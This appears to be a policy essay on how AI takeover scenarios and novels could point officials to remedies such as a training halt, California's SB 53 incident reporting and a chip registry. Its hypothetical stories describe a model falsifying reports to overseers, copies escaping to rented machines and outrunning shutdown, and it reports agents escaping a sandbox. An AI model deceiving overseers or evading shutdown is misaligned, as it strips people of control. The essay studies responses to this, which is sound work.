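The list has two drawbacks for a takeover story. CFG judged each measure by whether it strengthens Europe's position, not by whether it makes a takeover less likely. One of its most urgent options, creating zones where companies can build data centres quickly, might give Europe more influence over AI but would also add to the computing power that a rogue system could use.

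The other drawback is that the selection works against drastic remedies. CFG says its list may omit measures that suit only one future or face prohibitive political obstacles. A worldwide halt to training, which is not among the twenty options, fits both descriptions. It could be decisive in Takeoff, but in Plateau it would cost a great deal and prevent very little.

CFG's method therefore tends to favour measures that few people would regret, while scenario scrutiny tends to favour measures that suit the future its author expects. A writer could use CFG's method to find candidate measures and scenario scrutiny to see whether any of them would matter during a takeover attempt. Officials may find CFG's list harder to use than it looks, because CFG warns them against picking out single items. It thinks the options depend on one another, and neither the European Commission nor any single country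 could carry out all of them.

### One discovery, three stories

Suppose a novelist writes a scene in which an engineer at an American frontier developer finds that the company's best model, used only by its staff, has been falsifying the reports its overseers rely on. Her managers correct the reports, keep the model running and tell nobody outside the company. In all three versions of the story below, an AI system eventually takes control.

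The engineer's memo reaches the president, who persuades the company to switch the model off. A company in another country is halfway through training a model by the same method, and its government won't stop while it is catching up. The two leaders spend the summer discussing a worldwide halt, but they can't agree on who would inspect the data centres. The foreign model escapes in the autumn.

Two other companies have seen the same behaviour in their own models, and each has attributed it to a fault in its own training. No law requires any of the three to tell a regulator. Eight months later, an investigator compares their internal memos and recognises the pattern within an hour. By then all three models are helping to design their successors.

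A takeover story could point officials to a registry of large computing sites. Suppose an engineer phones an official to warn about her company's AI model, and the official believes her. The company shuts the model down that evening, but a copy is already running on rented machines elsewhere. Officials are ready to cut the power, then discover that nobody in government knows which buildings hold enough chips to run the copy. They need nine days to find the right building, and the copy moves after six.

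The engineer discovers the same thing each time. The novelist chooses only where the fatal mistake occurs, and that choice determines which office a worried reader would call, as with Stone's causal stories.

### How the three remedies score

| Remedy | Is the act named? | Which office has the power and the money? | Does the technique exist? | Does it work without rivals' consent? | Can officials tell it is done? | Adequacy against a takeover |
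|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt to training | Yes | None | Partly | No | Partly | High, if it held |
| Duty to report incidents | Yes | A state office in California; no federal one yet | Yes | Yes | Partly | Low |
| Chip registry | Yes | The president, through several agencies | Mostly | Yes, for a first version | Mostly | Low without a limit on training |

The halt gets a "yes" on the first question because MIRI and others have drafted agreements, but only a "partly" on the third because the equipment for checking compliance isn't ready. In the story, a halt in the spring would have prevented the creation of the model that escaped. The first company's model had already finished training, so even a halt, the most powerful remedy, would still have required someone to switch that model off.

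The score for the reporting duty depends on where the company is. Washington has only bills, but California already has such a law, SB 53, so a novelist who set the second version in San Francisco would have to explain why it didn't help. Under the law, deception counts as an incident only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and according to a California Assembly analysis, the bill also left out deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The fictional managers could plausibly tell their lawyers that a test had provoked the false reports, or that the reports were trivial.

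A takeover story could draw on a real precedent. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August 2026 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

The company would have one more chance to tell the state. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The company might mention the falsified reports in a summary, or it might describe the risk as low. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The office can't easily see which reports are missing, so the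 answer to the last of the five questions is only "partly".

A reporting duty scores low on adequacy because a report doesn't oblige anyone to stop. In the second version of the story, it would have let a regulator notice that three companies had the same problem, which is valuable, but someone with other powers would still have had to act. A better liar than the one there might also never be caught.

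The registry does best on the five questions, though a first count would miss Chinese-made chips. It scores low on adequacy because it helps only after someone has noticed the escape, and only if the copy runs in a building large enough to be listed. A copy spread over thousands of small machines would be much harder to find.

A halt scores worst on the five questions but would protect best against a takeover, while the two remedies officials could use, a report and a count, would do little by themselves. This is partly because a halt stops the work most likely to lead to a takeover, whereas a report or a count would require people to give up almost nothing.

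Three examples can't establish a rule, and there are exceptions in both directions. A president can easily order that only people may launch nuclear missiles, and that would be an excellent remedy for the computer in *Colossus*. A single EU capital market would be extremely hard to achieve and would do almost nothing about a rogue model. Usability and adequacy conflict most when the danger comes from something powerful people want to keep doing.

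When a measure is too small to be expected to change the ending of an author's default story, Turner and Kokotajlo suggest that the author look for a story in which it does matter, then ask how likely that story is and how far it departs from the default. All three versions above depart from it in some way. The halt would have needed a rival government to stop while it was behind. The reporting law would have needed managers to write honestly about something embarrassing, and the registry would have needed an escaped model to choose a large building. The second and third assumptions seem easier to believe than the first, but a writer who relies on them should state them.

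### The risk of false comfort

The most obvious objection to small measures is that they let everyone feel the problem is under control. People who share Nate Soares's view that only a full shutdown would be enough have good reason to worry about this. A legislature may focus on AI for only a few weeks after a crisis, and if it uses them to pass a reporting law, it may not return to the subject for years.

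California's experience offers some support. In September 2026, after the hack, a reporter asked Governor Newsom's office about his 2024 veto of SB 1047, a broader bill that would also have required annual outside audits. A spokesperson answered that the question ignored the later law, SB 53. The office was using the smaller law as a reason not to discuss the larger bill. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have put state policy about two years ahead.

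Newsom had made the false-comfort argument himself when he vetoed SB 1047. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his veto message, which warned that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models. Almost any partial measure is open to this charge, so the argument can be used to block a strong bill as easily as a weak one. Critics who use it need to show that rejecting the smaller measure would make the larger one more likely. In California, SB 1047 had failed before anyone wrote the smaller bill, SB 53, so SB 53 can't have prevented it from passing.

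KQED also notes that companies report incidents under SB 53 to the state rather than to the public. Voters who hear of no incidents might therefore assume there is no danger, when the reports may be confidential or no incident may have met the reporting threshold.

### What a small measure can leave behind

One counterargument is that small measures produce the information and staff that a larger decision would need. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may be stuck with rules that don't work, but if they wait, they leave people exposed. A law that makes companies disclose what they know is meant to ease the dilemma by giving later lawmakers evidence. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last.

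They also identify choices that officials still have to make under the existing law, such as how detailed a company's safety framework must be and how to sort incoming incident reports. A story could point to these choices. In the second version, the investigator might have made the discovery eight months earlier if comparing reports from different companies had been someone's job at a state office. Creating that job is much easier than passing a law.

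Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, a small example of how a modest law can draw expertise into government. But expertise also moves to AI companies. Another co-writer has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has gone to OpenAI.

The best evidence for starting small is what happened after the hack. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, the stage at which its agents had escaped. The company had obvious reasons to look cooperative, and a state law may suit it better than a stricter federal one. Still, because the 2025 compromise had passed, legislators had a text to amend and an office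 already responsible for it. By then, New York and Illinois had passed similar laws.

Passing the three small state laws did not make the lawmakers who wrote them complacent. In September, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called the hack a warning shot and asked the leading companies to agree on a pace of development that outsiders would verify (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). They said this should not replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond. They had to ask because their laws did not let them order such an agreement. Wiener did not call for a full pause, partly because anyone can already download many capable models.

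Whether a small measure is worth the attention probably depends on whether it helps achieve the larger one. A warning label on chatbots contributes nothing to a halt, but incident reports could give a president the evidence to propose one, and a registry would show inspectors where to go once governments had agreed to it.

The three stories could therefore become a single one. Reports from three companies reach the same official, who notices the pattern. The registry shows which data centres could train or run such a model. The president then goes to Beijing with evidence and a list of places to inspect, instead of an engineer's memo. This fourth version might still end badly, since Beijing could refuse and the model could move faster than the diplomats. But particular officials could begin the first two steps this year, and a reader could see how they lead to the third.

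The weakness of starting with small measures is that the full sequence takes time. If companies are two years from a system that could take over, a sequence that needs five years is no remedy, and Soares would be right that it uses up effort. Someone who expects the danger in the 2040s has much less reason to skip the early steps. Writers who recommend small measures ought to say when they expect the danger, because the value of their advice depends on it.

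### What a writer who recommends nothing can claim

Many writers would rather describe a danger than propose a policy. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026 by GO-Science, the British government's science office, shows one honest way to do that and still give officials something to do. It recommends no policy for AI, and its five scenarios leave out any policy intervention by the British government so that officials can use them to test their own plans. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* reports that departments should ask how they would meet their objectives in each scenario, and that they can also use the scenarios for contingency planning.

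CFG likewise says that its scenarios clarify assumptions and identify decision points, and don't predict a single outcome.

A novelist can fairly make similar claims, for instance that a chain of events is possible, that a certain person could have acted differently at a certain moment, and that the outcome depended on an assumption the reader is free to reject. But a story can't show that a policy would have worked, because its author decides what works in it, and a vivid ending doesn't make the danger more probable.

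A novel can't easily be completely neutral about remedies. GO-Science can leave out one government's response because that government is its reader. A novel's officials have to do something, and the three versions above show that choosing how they fail already suggests a remedy. An author who blames everything on rivalry between two countries has made a case for a treaty, even if they deny it in the foreword. Admitting this would be fairer than claiming that the story has no policy in it.

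A scenario writer can help officials without advising them. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its first priority was being right and its second was writing clearly for a wide audience, with particular powerful groups "maybe third". A writer with those priorities could still add half a page that lists the offices in the plot and identifies which of their powers are real. For *AI 2027*, the list would mark the Defense Production Act as real and the Oversight Committee as invented.
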